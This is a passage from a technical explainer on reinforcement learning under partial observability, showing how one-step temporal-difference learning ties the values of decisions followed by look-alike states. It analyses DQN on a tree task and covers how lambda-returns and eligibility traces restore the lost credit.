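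The result is also the same when the views change from step to step, as they do in the confounding version of the tree task. If every wait state draws its image at random from the same pool of 100, a table learner has 100 entries to fill instead of one. The images are interchangeable, so all the entries converge to the same number, but this takes longer.

### Why the agent learns to navigate but not to choose

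The same calculation works for the tree task of Soltoggio and colleagues, in the version where only the wait states look alike and an agent without memory could behave perfectly. This example uses two branches at each decision, a depth of 2 and a wait probability of 0.9.

Suppose the agent already follows the navigation policy and so earns the reward in a quarter of its episodes. It sees W 30 times in an average run. After 27 of those views it sees W again, after two it comes to a decision, and after one it reaches an end. Each decision has the value γV(W), because W comes next whatever the turn. The balance of targets therefore gives

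V(W) = 0.25 / (30 − 27γ − 2γ²)

which is about 0.191 at γ = 0.99. The table compares the resulting action values with the true ones, assuming that the agent acts correctly from then on.

| Action | TD value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| First decision, correct turn | 0.189 | 0.817 |
| First decision, wrong turn | 0.189 | 0 |
| Second decision on the correct branch, correct turn | 0.189 | 0.908 |
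| Second decision on the correct branch, wrong turn | 0.189 | 0 |
| Second decision on the wrong branch, either turn | 0.189 | 0 |
| Waiting at any decision | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting at W | 0.191 | 0 to 0.917 |
| Turning at W | 0 | 0 |

An agent that picks the highest-valued choice in each row will wait at W and turn at decision points. Its values don't favor one turn over another, so it stays with the navigation policy.

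The difference comes from how soon the agent observes the result of each mistake. Turning at W, or waiting at a decision, immediately ends the episode with a reward of 0, so the one-step target for that action is the actual outcome, not an estimate. As long as the agent occasionally finds the reward, V(W) stays above zero, and ending the episode this way has a lower value than continuing. A wrong turn also loses the reward, but the agent sees W next, so the one-step target uses the usual V(W).

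At the second decision, an agent that took the wrong branch at the first turn can no longer reach the reward, and it sees an image that occurs only on that branch. TD computes the image's value from the W that follows, so the value comes out at 0.189 like the others, although the agent could in principle learn that the image is worthless. Even if the value were zero, the wait states between the two decisions would average it with the value of the correct branch before it reached the first turn.

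### A tie at one decision can spoil the next

An agent that can't tell two turns apart can lose more than what depends on those turns. Pendrith and McGarity (1998), in *An Analysis of Direct Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Domains*, studied what happens when standard methods treat observations as states. The 1997 workshop version, *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games*, has an example with two decisions in a row, at A and then at B. The agent sees the same B whatever it did at A, and the reward depends on both choices.

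| Choice at A | Choice at B | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

The best policy is to choose 1 both times. It needs no memory, since the agent makes the same choice at B every time. But one-step Q-learning gives both choices at A the same value, because both lead to B without reward. If the agent then picks them equally often, choice 0 at B earns 0.5 on average and choice 1 earns 0. The agent comes to prefer 0 at B and averages 0.5 per episode, a quarter of what the best policy earns. This happens even if the agent starts with the best policy.

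This example proves the conjecture by Singh and colleagues that Q-learning does not, in general, find the best memoryless policy that makes a fixed choice at each observation.

Monte Carlo learning does better here because it estimates each choice's value from the reward that actually followed. In the left-right task, it gives the left turn its true value of 0.904 and the right turn 0. Pendrith and McGarity proved more generally that, with undiscounted rewards, the best observation-based policy is stable if the agent learns from the full return after its first visit to each observation. Stable means that no other choice looks better in the estimates the agent learns while following the policy. Changing the choice at one observation changes the agent's total expected reward by the change in that observation's estimate times the chance of visiting it. A change that looked better in the estimates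 would therefore increase the total expected reward, which is impossible if the policy is already the best.

Stability doesn't guarantee that the agent will find that policy. In the table above, choosing 0 both times is stable under Monte Carlo learning too. It earns 1, and changing either choice alone would lower that to 0 or −2.

The proof also fails with discounting if an observation occurs early in some episodes and late in others, because the observation's value estimate ignores how long the agent took to reach it. *Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Perkins, 2001) dealt with this by discounting every reward from the start of the episode. In a test on an 11-square grid, the agent could see only whether the squares to its left and right were open. By episode 4,551, all 100 runs with memoryless policies had settled on a policy that no single change could improve.

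### How much does a landmark help?

Real corridors are rarely uniform, so suppose that each wait state in the left-right task shows a landmark unique to its road with probability m, and shows W otherwise. We set γ = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, which makes the true action gap at D equal to 1.

Let G be the difference in value between the left road's landmark and the right road's. With probability 1/n the landmark is the last view before the end, where the rewards differ by 1. Otherwise another landmark follows with probability m and passes on the difference G, or W follows and passes on nothing, because it has the same value on both roads. So

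G = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)mG

The agent sees a landmark straight after the turn with probability m, which makes the gap at D equal to mG, or

m / (n − (n − 1)m)

With ten wait states and landmarks on half of the views, the gap is 0.09 instead of 1. It rises to 0.47 when nine views out of ten have landmarks. A person would need only one landmark to tell which road they were on, and the agent sees plenty, but one-step TD loses part of the gap every time W appears.

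If the landmark is always in the same place and the other nine views are W, the gap is exactly zero. A landmark right after the turn takes its value from the W that follows it, which is the same on both roads. A landmark right before the reward has the correct value, but W averages that value with the value of its counterpart on the other road. A distinguishable step restores the lost information only if no shared view separates it from the turn or the reward, or if the agent can remember it.

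In one case, a distinguishable step even makes the problem worse. Perkins describes a task in which the good choice leads through a distinct observation B to a shared observation C, and then to a reward of 1. The bad choice leads straight to C and then to a reward of −1. Only the good choice leads to B, so B should have a high value. But Q-learning gives B the value of C discounted by one step, and gives the good choice the value of C discounted by two steps.

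Suppose the agent takes the choice it rates higher 90% of the time, with γ = 0.9. While it favours the good choice, C is worth 0.8 on average. The good choice then has a value of 0.648 and the bad one 0.72, because the bad one gets to C sooner. Once the agent switches to the bad choice, C is worth −0.8, and the good choice has the higher value, at −0.648 against −0.72, because it takes longer to reach C. The agent therefore keeps switching between the two policies, although their rewards differ greatly. Monte Carlo estimates would quickly show which choice is better.

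### When the agent's behaviour follows its estimates

The fixed point in the left-right task assumed a fixed share of left turns. A learning agent changes its behaviour as its estimates change, and this can break the tie.

An agent might take the turn with the higher estimate in 90% of episodes and pick at random in the rest. If it favours left, it turns left 95% of the time and V(W) climbs towards 0.872. The estimate for left follows closely, while the estimate for right is updated only once in twenty episodes and lags behind, so left stays ahead. If the agent favours right instead, V(W) falls and the estimate for right falls with it. The estimate for left is rarely updated, so it keeps its older, higher value and the agent soon switches to left.

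Out-of-date estimates therefore push this agent towards the correct turn, so a simple table learner may well do better than chance here. Pendrith and McGarity's argument needs the same qualification, since it assumes that equal values lead to equally frequent choices. But the advantage is fragile, because exploration keeps moving the estimate for turning right towards the same target of 0.863. Once the difference between the two estimates is smaller than their random fluctuations, the agent can switch to the wrong turn for a while. A learner with a replay memory should benefit less, because it keeps retraining on old turns of both kinds using the current value of W.

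The constant switching in Perkins's example has a different cause. When an agent favours the action with the higher estimate, a tiny change in the estimates can reverse its behaviour, which then changes the estimates. Smoother rules avoid these jumps. Softmax selection, for example, gives every action a nonzero probability that rises gradually with the action's estimated value. *On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa* (Perkins and Pendrith, 2002) proved that under any rule without jumps, there is at least one set of values at which the updates balance.

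Those balanced values may be useless. In the left-right task, both turns lead to W, so they must have equal values at any such point, and softmax then chooses them equally often. The only resting point is therefore the original one, with q = 0.5. In Perkins's task, too, the agent can rest only where it chooses at random. If the good choice were more common, C would have a positive value and the direct, bad route would look better, so the bad choice would have to be more common, which is a contradiction. Assuming that the bad choice is more common leads to the same kind of contradiction.

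The 2002 result left open whether learning reaches a balanced point. In *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration*, Perkins and Precup (2002) studied a method that alternates between estimating a policy's values with Sarsa and adjusting the policy. They proved that it converges to the same policy from any starting point, provided that the policy keeps exploring and responds gently enough to changes in the estimates. They point out that the proof does not show how good that policy is. A gentle response also limits how strongly the agent can favour an action it correctly believes to be better.

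*Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) extends the convergence results to agents that keep a summary of the past, called an agent state, such as the last four frames or the contents of a memory. It proves that a regularized form of Q-learning converges almost surely to a definite limit when it uses such summaries. If the summary drops the turn at the crossing before the reward arrives, learning still converges, but in the left-right task the limit gives both turns the same value.

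### A good policy that learning doesn't find

Aliasing can also limit which policies an agent can carry out. Singh and colleagues give an example with two states that look the same, where the action that earns a reward of 1 in one state earns −1 in the other, and each reward of 1 moves the agent to the other state. An agent that can tell the states apart earns 1 at every step, for a return of 100 at γ = 0.99. One that always takes the same action earns 1 once and then −1 at every later step, for a return of −98. Choosing at random raises the average return to 0, but no learning rule could bring a memoryless agent close to 100.

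"Turn left at D" is a good memoryless policy for the left-right task, but TD learning fails to find it because of the values it estimates along the way. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) separates the loss caused by using only memoryless policies from the loss caused by learning in a continuous control problem, where the loss from learning is larger.

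One way to test this diagnosis is to give the learner the true state during training, which is possible in a simulator, while the policy still acts on observations alone. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) analyses this approach for methods with an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that estimates their values. If the critic receives only the agent state, its bootstrapped equation still has exactly one solution, but that solution generally differs from the true values.

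For a critic without access to the state, the bound on the error after a finite amount of training includes extra terms. These terms measure the difference between what the full history implies about the true state and what the agent state implies. Just after a left turn, for example, the history shows that the agent is in the first wait state on the left road, while W alone leaves twenty possible states, half of them on the wrong road.

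These terms disappear when the critic sees the true state. In the left-right task, such a critic would learn values of 0.904 for left and 0 for right, and an actor that sees only D could use them to choose correctly. The proof covers critics that are linear in fixed features, and it compares upper bounds on the error, so it doesn't guarantee faster learning on every task. In both the proof and the example, the problem is value estimates that average over states the critic can't distinguish.

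A larger network or more data would not correct those averages. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) therefore treats aliasing separately from the error of fitting a network to its targets. In the left-right task, a network that fitted its targets perfectly would output 0.454 for both turns. A real network never fits perfectly, so its outputs for the two turns will differ slightly, and the agent will choose a turn based on that difference, which has nothing to do with the reward.

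## What DQN learns in the tree task and what its features leave out

Ladosz and colleagues trained a DQN on the tree task and recorded its features to see how it deals with this tie. *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022) describes the same study with extra tests and explains the features more clearly.

The network is small. Its three convolutional layers pick out local patterns in the 12-by-12-pixel image, and another layer condenses the result into 16 features. The last layer has three outputs, one for waiting and one for each of the two turns. Each output is a weighted sum of the 16 features.

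### Features for waiting and features for turning

On a tree with one decision point, DQN gave similar features to all the wait images and different features to the decision image, although the wait images have little in common. In effect, the features grouped the images by the type of action they require.

The next tree had two decisions on each path, and only its wait states looked alike. DQN again separated waiting from turning, but its features for the two decision images were nearly the same. The agent reached an end of the tree and chose its turns at random.

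The features of wait states and decision points can't be literally the same, because an agent that confused them would turn in the corridors and fail. An early version of the paper describes them as the same, but Pilly's account has two groups of features, one for each kind of state, which fits the behaviour.

Finally, the researchers added a second output layer, a Hebbian module that strengthens the links between recent features and actions when a reward arrives. The features of the two decision images then differed clearly, and the combined agent made the correct turns.

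The agent can reach some end of the tree if it only distinguishes images that call for waiting from images that call for turning, so two groups of features are enough for a navigation policy. To reach the rewarded end, it also has to know which turn is correct and, if the correct turn differs between decisions, which decision it is facing.

### Equal targets give the network no reason to separate the decisions

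In the earlier example with two decisions, the one-step targets at every decision point were 0 for waiting and 0.189 for either turn. A network that outputs these values for every decision image therefore has no average error, and it can produce them using the same features for all the images.

Training also pushes the features of the decision images in the same direction. If the agent takes action a and the TD error is δ, a gradient step moves the current image's features along δwₐ, where wₐ is the last layer's 16 weights for that action. Early in training, both turns have positive errors at both decisions, so if the agent picks the turns equally often, the features of both images move along the same mixture of the two turns' weights.

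The loss doesn't require identical features, though. Only three outputs are computed from the 16 features, so the features of two images can differ in 13 independent ways without affecting the action values. One-step TD doesn't push the network to create or remove such differences, and some may be left over from its random starting weights. Ladosz and colleagues show the features over a single episode for each test, without an untrained network for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the similarity came from training.

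It is also unclear how long the networks had trained. According to Pilly, every snapshot was taken after the agent had started to earn the maximum reward consistently. But an agent that turns at random at two decisions would miss the reward in three episodes out of four, so the description cannot apply to it.

### Are the merged features the cause?

Ladosz and colleagues conclude that if DQN can't learn the path to the reward, it also can't learn the separate features that correct decisions need. That is a reasonable reading for this network and task, because DQN's only training signal is the TD error, and the error after a turn contains no information about which turn was better.

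The claim is too strong as a general rule, because a network can use signals other than reward to learn to tell images apart. For example, it could learn to predict how many steps apart two images are.

Separate features would not have solved the problem. A look-up table has a separate entry for every decision image, which is as much separation as any network could achieve, yet one-step TD still gives both turns the same value. The merged features are therefore better understood as a result of the equal targets than as their cause.

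One of Pilly's tests comes close to checking this. The researchers removed the layers that compute features and gave DQN's last layer a separate input for each observation. An all-knowing guide led the agent to the reward in every episode, so it didn't need to explore. DQN still struggled to make good decisions after ten episodes. But the test mainly measures how fast DQN learns, and ten episodes is very few for a method that learns in small steps. A guided agent never takes the wrong turn, so a table that started at zero would rank the correct turn first as soon as a little value had reached the wait states.

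Merged features can still cause a separate problem. Suppose the correct turns are left and then right. If the network gets evidence that left is better at the first decision, its estimate for left also rises at the second, where left is wrong. The evidence from the two decisions then cancels out. To learn both turns, the network must first represent the two images differently, and only errors that differ between the images can teach it to do so.

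Ladosz and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the right features depend on the agent's actions and the actions depend on the features. Better actions alone would not solve it, because one-step TD eventually gives both turns the same value, however often the agent picks the correct one.

### Why did the features separate with the module?

The module's outputs add to DQN's action values, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The researchers also changed DQN's loss so that the target includes the module's output. If M(s′, a) is that output for action a at the next observation, the target becomes

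r + γ max [Q(s′, a) + M(s′, a)]

with the maximum over the available actions.

This change can't explain the separation by itself. Both turns lead to images from the same pool, and the module receives the same features as DQN's last layer, so the average of that maximum is the same for both turns and both decisions. The one-step targets therefore stay equal as long as the wait states look alike.

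A possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that the agent takes some turns much more often than others. Once the module favours left at the first decision and right at the second, the replay memory fills with those turns, and the estimates for the rare turns can lag, as in the left-right task. Training would then push the features of the first image along the weights for left and those of the second along the weights for right.

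The test with the module provides some evidence against a simple version of this account. DQN's own outputs were still equal for both turns, and the module's output determined the turn. A lasting lag would have made DQN's output higher for one turn. The lag could have been temporary, though. Occasional exploratory turns would make the estimates equal again, but the features could remain different in directions that don't affect the outputs.

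Selection may also have contributed. If the correct turns differ, the module can recommend them only if the two images already have somewhat different features. Runs that happened to start with distinct features would therefore be more likely to succeed, and the snapshots came from successful agents. A useful control would be to make a plain DQN take the correct turns most of the time, keep its standard loss, and record its features from the start of training.

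### Scores and chance

The researchers compared DQN and the Hebbian agent with several other methods, using six training runs with different random seeds for each:

- REINFORCE adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, using the observed returns.
- A2C combines an actor with a critic.
- QRDQN+LSTM is a variant of DQN with a recurrent memory.
- AMRL, which they added later, combines such a memory with averages over time.

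The table sets their results beside the odds of finding the reward. The odds come from the formulas of Soltoggio and colleagues.

| Decisions | Wait probability | Wait images | Reward under random play | Reward under a navigation policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | One per state | 1 in 27 | 1 in 2 | All agents learned the task |
| 1 | 0.5 | 64, shared | 1 in 75 | 1 in 2 | DQN got about 50% of the reward; the others solved the task |
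| 2 | 0 | Shared | 1 in 243 | 1 in 4 | DQN's score dropped further; the Hebbian agent and QRDQN+LSTM did well |
| 2 | 0.5 | 64, shared | 1 in 1,125 | 1 in 4 | A2C learned fastest; the Hebbian agent and AMRL reached similar scores; DQN and QRDQN+LSTM did worse |
| 2 | 0.9 | 64, shared | 1 in 83,349 | 1 in 4 | The Hebbian agent and AMRL were well ahead |
| 2 | 0.9 | 500, shared | 1 in 83,349 | 1 in 4 | The Hebbian agent was ahead of all the others |

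The clearest test has one decision and 64 wait images. The decision has its own image, so the agent needs no memory. DQN got about half of the reward, as would an agent that always reached an end and turned at random. The balance of targets predicts this result. With γ = 0.99, one-step TD gives both turns a value of 0.476, although the correct turn is worth 0.980 and the wrong one is worth 0.

An average of 50% is ambiguous, however. Pilly notes that agents in the hardest test tended either to solve the task and score 1 or to score 0. The six DQN runs could all have turned at random, or three could have turned correctly every time and three wrongly every time. The second pattern would be unsurprising for DQN, because a tiny accidental difference between the two estimates produces the same turn in every episode until the difference reverses. Both patterns are consistent with tied estimates,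 but a 50% average could also come from a method that really learns the task in half of its runs.

Six runs are also few for scores of this kind. If each run were equally likely to score 0 or 1, the mean of six would have a standard error of 0.20. For an example with five successes in six runs, Pilly reports a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.14. The standard deviation of those six scores is about 0.37, so 0.14 looks more like a standard error. He reports that the Hebbian agent led A2C, AMRL and REINFORCE by 33% or more in the more complex tests, but four successful runs against three would be enough for a lead of that size.

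The researchers also tuned every method by hand, they say for its best performance. But a group usually knows its own method better than the alternatives, and hand-tuning leaves no record of how much effort went into each.

### Too few rewards or too little credit?

Rare rewards could also explain some of the low scores. Until the agent finds its first reward, every return is zero, so it cannot learn that waiting in a corridor is better than turning there. It has to find that first reward through more or less random behaviour.

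In 10,000 episodes of random play, an agent would find the reward about 133 times with one decision and a wait probability of 0.5. With two decisions, it would find the reward 41 times at a wait probability of 0 and 9 times at 0.5. That is enough to start learning, and the agent would find the reward far more often once it could navigate. A2C quickly solved the last of these trees, which confirms that an agent could reach the reward. DQN therefore scored poorly on these three trees mostly because it failed to credit the right turns.

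In the tree with a wait probability of 0.9, a random agent has an 89% chance of finding no reward in 10,000 episodes. Pilly puts the rate at one reward in 290,000 steps. A2C did badly here too, although the decisions are the same as in the tree it had solved. An agent's score on this tree depends heavily on how soon it first finds the reward and how much it learns from a handful of successes. The Hebbian agent's lead may come mainly from fast learning, which Ladosz and colleagues list among its strengths. The lead is weaker evidence of how well the method assigns credit when rewards are plentiful.

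Increasing the number of wait images from 64 to 500 doesn't make the reward rarer, so a fall in scores between those two tests must have another cause. With 500 images, the network has to learn to recognise many more images as wait images, and an agent with memory sees any given sequence of images less often.

Giving a reward of −1 in the fail state, which Soltoggio and colleagues mention makes the task easier, would help separate the two problems. The agent could then learn to navigate before it had ever found the reward, because every navigation error would be penalized immediately. Once it had learned, it would find the reward in about a quarter of its episodes, even at a wait probability of 0.9. If DQN still turned at random, rare rewards could not be the reason.

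### The Minecraft maze

The researchers also tested the agents in their Minecraft maze, which has two junctions and takes at least 30 steps to cross. The agent can go left, right or forward. Turning in a corridor ends the episode, while turning at a junction also moves the agent one step forward. Over six runs, the Hebbian agent scored higher on average than DQN.

The early version of the paper is inconsistent about its baselines. The text reports only one, because the maze took a lot of compute to run, but a caption says that the Hebbian agent beat both DQN and A2C. In Pilly's later account, the Hebbian agent has a higher average than every baseline.

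The maze shows that the result isn't limited to small artificial images, but it is a poor test of credit assignment. If the agent has to choose correctly among three actions about 28 times, uniform random play would find the reward roughly once in 20 trillion episodes. Any agent that found it must have strongly tended to walk forward, perhaps because its untrained network gave that action the highest value. Differences in the scores could therefore reflect how strongly each agent tended to walk forward as well as how well it learned.

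### Views that differ only slightly

Unlike the wait images in the tree task, the views along two real roads usually differ a little. The parked cars on the left road might be slightly darker than those on the right. A look-up table with separate entries for the two views would learn the correct values, but a neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

Even mild blurring can add up under TD. Suppose a network reproduces only 90% of the difference between its targets for a view on the left road and the matching view on the right. At the last pair of views, the rewards differ by 1 and the estimates by 0.9. Those estimates are the targets for the previous pair, whose estimates differ by 0.81. Without discounting, the action gap at the turn is 0.35 after ten pairs and 0.04 after thirty, instead of 1. Monte Carlo learning uses the actual rewards as targets for every pair,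 so the estimates for each pair differ by 0.9 and the action gap at the turn is 1.

Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) call this kind of spread "leakage propagation" in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*. They studied an agent that moves randomly through rooms on a 400-by-300 map and knows its exact coordinates. It moves 20 units at a time and cannot cross walls. Small circular zones give a reward of 30. Two points on either side of a wall have almost the same coordinates, but their values can be very different because the path between them may be long or may not exist.

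The researchers trained networks on 100 random walks of up to 2,000 steps and compared the estimates with nearly exact values calculated from 1,000 simulated walks per grid point. The errors stayed close to the walls with Monte Carlo targets but spread far into the rooms with TD targets. One map had two separate rooms, with a reward only in the lower one. The true value was zero everywhere in the upper room, but TD overestimated it there and appeared to underestimate the values in the lower room.

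They also proved that the leakage has to occur in a simple chain of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The agent steps right with probability p, which is below one half, and left with probability q = 1 − p. There are no rewards, so every true value is 0. To imitate an error next to a wall, they fix the estimate of state 0 at some wrong value α. Monte Carlo learning would leave all the other states at 0. TD instead settles on the value αrˢ for state s, where

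r = [1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)] / (2pγ)

A local error spreads further when the agent gives more weight to the future. For p = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, r is about 0.956, so 64% of the original error remains ten states away. At γ = 0.9, only 5% remains.

A result by Ollivier, which Penedones and colleagues apply to their maps, helps to explain this. When a policy makes each move as often in one direction as in the other, as a random walk does, TD minimises the sum of two terms. The first measures how much the error changes from one state to the next and has weight γ. The second measures the error itself and has weight 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the second term's weight is only 0.01, so a large error that is nearly the same everywhere adds little to the sum. The formula doesn't cover the tree task, where the agent can never go back.

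The researchers first made features by hand, transforming the coordinates so that points on opposite sides of a wall were far apart. TD's error fell sharply and the leakage disappeared. They then tried to learn such features without using rewards. One network learned to predict how far apart in time two points on a walk were. Another learned successor features, here the agent's average future position, with later positions counting for less. Both sets of learned features lowered TD's error over 20 runs, but by less than the hand-made ones. The researchers recommend learning the successor features from complete walks, because learning them by TD would cause the same leakage.

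These experiments show that a network can learn to separate similar states before it learns anything about reward. The method works by enlarging differences already present in the input, such as those between the coordinates on the two sides of a wall, so it cannot separate identical wait images.

### Do networks trained by TD blur states or memorise them?

The leakage results might suggest that TD makes networks generalise too much. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, found the opposite tendency. They measured interference, which is how much an update for one input changes the network's output for another. For inputs u and v and network output f, it is the inner product of two gradients with respect to the network's weights:

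∇f(u) · ∇f(v)

Positive interference between u and v means that raising the estimate for u also raises the estimate for v. A look-up table has zero interference between different states.

In one experiment, agents uncovered a hidden picture one small window at a time and had to classify it. Among the networks that learned by TD, those with less interference tended to do worse on new pictures than on the training pictures, a sign that they had memorised the training set. In ordinary image classification, networks with less interference generalised better. The relationship for TD was clear only with enough training data, and was weak when the researchers pooled training sets of all sizes.

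They also trained networks on three Atari games and measured how an update for one frame affected the error for frames up to 30 steps before or after it. When the targets came from a finished, well-trained network, an update usually reduced the error on frames within about ten steps. With ordinary Q-learning, this benefit was less than a tenth as large and faded faster, and with some optimisers the error rose slightly instead. When the researchers relied less on bootstrapping, the gradients for neighbouring frames became more alike. They hypothesise that shifting targets push a network towards memorising individual states.

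*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, a 2022 thesis, reports a similar pattern.

 

In the thesis's experiments, value-based agents trained with TD updated their estimates much as a look-up table would. In networks trained with policy gradients, which adjust the agent's choices directly, an update for one state affected other states more.

These findings are compatible with leakage, since even if a network blurs few states together, bootstrapping can carry the resulting error further. The findings also suggest that the calculations for look-up tables are a fair guide to DQN. The merged features in the tree task are not an exception, because the unrelated images to which DQN gave nearly the same features also had the same targets, so treating them alike caused no error.

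Delay alone doesn't prevent a network from learning useful features. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a family of artificial tasks with H stages and a separate small network for each stage. The analysis copies the target network after every gradient step, so no stage has time to fit its targets properly. An earlier stage with no reward of its own can still learn useful features from a later stage's rough estimates. The signal moves back one stage per update, and the number of updates needed grows roughly in proportion to H times the number of input dimensions.

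Training the whole network also worked much better than training only the last layer. With n input dimensions, the first informative update moved the predictions towards the useful signal 2(n + 1) times as strongly, or 22 times for ten dimensions.

The proof requires the average target to vary enough with the current observation. It can in these tasks because the current observation and action affect which observation is likely to come next. At a decision point in the tree task, neither the image nor the direction of the turn affects which observation is likely to come next. The targets there differ only between waiting and turning, which is the only distinction DQN's features showed.

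## Looking further ahead before relying on estimates

One-step TD gives both turns in the left-right task the same value because its target relies on the estimated value of the first view of W, which looks the same on either road. A target that includes rewards from more steps before using an estimate can include the outcome that follows the look-alike views.

### Longer returns

An n-step return adds up the rewards of n steps and then uses the value estimate of the state reached. Since n already counts wait states in the left-right task, k stands here for the number of steps in the return:

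G(k) = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k V(s_k)

With k = 1 this is the one-step TD target, and once k covers the rest of the episode it is the Monte Carlo return. With ten wait states, a ten-step return from the decision point still ends at W, so both turns get the same target. An eleven-step return includes the reward, so the targets are 0.904 for left and 0 for right, which is the full action gap.

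The right length is hard to choose when the delay is unknown or varies. The λ-return avoids the choice by averaging returns of every length, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ for each extra step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as an infinite sum, which begins

G^λ = (1 − λ) [G(1) + λG(2) + λ²G(3) + …]

At λ = 0 only the one-step return counts. At λ = 1 the average becomes the full observed return.

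In the left-right task, every return of n steps or fewer ends at W and equals γ^k V(W) after either turn. Every longer return contains the actual outcome, which is worth γ^n after a left turn and 0 after a right turn. These longer returns have a total weight of λ^n, so the action gap at the decision point is

(γλ)^n

The value of W cancels out, so the result holds however wrong that value is. The table gives the gap for γ = 0.99.

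| λ | 10 wait states | 33 wait states | 100 wait states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.00001 |
| 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.37 |

Each look-alike step multiplies the gap by γλ, while a step with its own image multiplies it only by γ. Landmarks therefore help more than they did under one-step TD. With a single landmark in a fixed place among nine views of W, the gap was zero at λ = 0. At λ = 0.9 without discounting, it is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

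In the tree task the waits vary in length, and the short ones help. With a wait probability of 0.9, look-alike wait states and λ = 0.9, the gap at the second decision on the correct branch is 0.45, while the true gap is 0.91. Assuming the agent turns correctly afterwards, the gap at the first decision is 0.20, while the true gap is 0.82. With a wait probability of 0.99, the first-decision gap falls to 0.006.

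Even a short fixed-length return reaches the reward in some of the quick runs. When the wait probability is 0.5, a five-step return gives the last turn a gap of 0.92, close to the true 0.98. A2C usually trains on returns of about that length, which may partly explain why it learned the two-decision tree with short waits so quickly.

### Eligibility traces

Eligibility traces let the learner compute the λ-return update step by step, without waiting for the episode to end. The learner keeps a number, called a trace, for each state-action pair. At every step it multiplies all the traces by γλ, adds 1 to the trace of the current pair, and then changes each estimate by the product of the learning rate, the TD error and that estimate's trace. If the learner applies these changes only when the episode ends, they add up to exactly the λ-return update.

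The left-right task shows why this works. The last TD error is larger by 1 after a left turn than after a right turn, but one-step TD uses it only to update W. With traces, the same error also updates the turn, scaled by (γλ)^n because the turn's trace has decayed for n steps.

In a neural network the trace has one entry per weight and accumulates the gradients of the network's outputs. DQN can't maintain such a trace in its usual form, because its replay memory supplies single transitions in random order. A DQN with longer returns normally stores short runs of consecutive steps instead. (The Hebbian module that Ladosz and colleagues added to DQN uses decaying traces too, with a different learning rule.)

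Traces have returned in "streaming" methods, which learn from each transition once and then discard it. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines them with a rule that sets the step size by how far an update should move the network's output. The resulting method often performs about as well as methods with a replay memory. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) adds traces to networks that have their own memory, and reports that the combination assigns credit over longer delays than simpler streaming agents can.

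### A small gap can disappear in noise

With 33 wait states and λ = 0.9, the left turn's expected value is still higher by 0.02. An agent that could average over unlimited experience would choose correctly, but a real agent has to detect that difference in noisy estimates.

Suppose each step adds random reward noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the value of W has already settled. The agent then needs about 790 visits to each turn at λ = 0.9 for the gap to equal two standard errors, and about four at λ = 1.

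Longer returns are noisier. In this example, raising λ from 0.9 to 1 makes the variance of the target five times as large, but it also makes the gap 32 times as large, which is well worth the extra noise. Lowering λ shrinks the signal from a distant outcome exponentially with the number of look-alike steps, while reducing the noise by only a limited amount.

Choosing λ is usually described as a tradeoff between variance and the bias that comes from wrong estimates. When every state is distinct, more training removes much of that bias, so a longer return mainly speeds up learning but adds variance. More training does not remove the bias caused by aliasing.

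Neural networks add their own errors, which can easily hide a difference of 0.02. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) describes this difficulty more generally, noting that ranking actions correctly by long-term value becomes hard when each action affects only a tiny part of the outcome.

### Why Q-learning cuts its traces

Q-learning is off-policy: it estimates what the best policy would earn while the agent follows a different one. Long returns can distort this estimate because they also reflect the agent's later actions. If an agent makes a good turn and then loses the reward through a random exploratory move, the observed return makes the turn look bad too. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) describes the same problem with stored data, where the return from a good action includes the effects of any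 poor actions an older policy took next.

Watkins's Q(λ) avoids this by erasing its traces at every exploratory move, and recent streaming versions do the same, as *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) explains. Erasing traces means that credit for a reward reaches back over fewer steps. If exploratory moves in the corridor do no harm and the agent makes one on a tenth of its steps, a trace survives ten wait states with probability 0.35, and the gap at λ = 0.9 falls from 0.32 to 0.11. With 33 wait states, only 3% of the traces survive.

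The tree task is different because taking any action other than waiting in a corridor ends the episode. Any run that finds the reward must have waited in every corridor, so once the agent has learned to wait, its successful runs lose their traces only at decisions. This can still hurt learning, because if the agent finds the reward by taking the turn it rates lower at the second decision, the trace is cut and the first turn gets no credit for that success.

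Importance sampling is a more exact correction. It weights each return by how much more or less likely the target policy was to take the same actions than the policy that took them. This weight is a product of one ratio per step, so it varies enormously over a long run, and methods such as Retrace and V-trace cap the ratios. Many agents leave their returns uncorrected. On the tree this would do limited damage. While the second turn is random, the correct first turn earns the reward only half the time, which halves its lead over the wrong turn but doesn't erase it.

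### An older comparison with Monte Carlo learning

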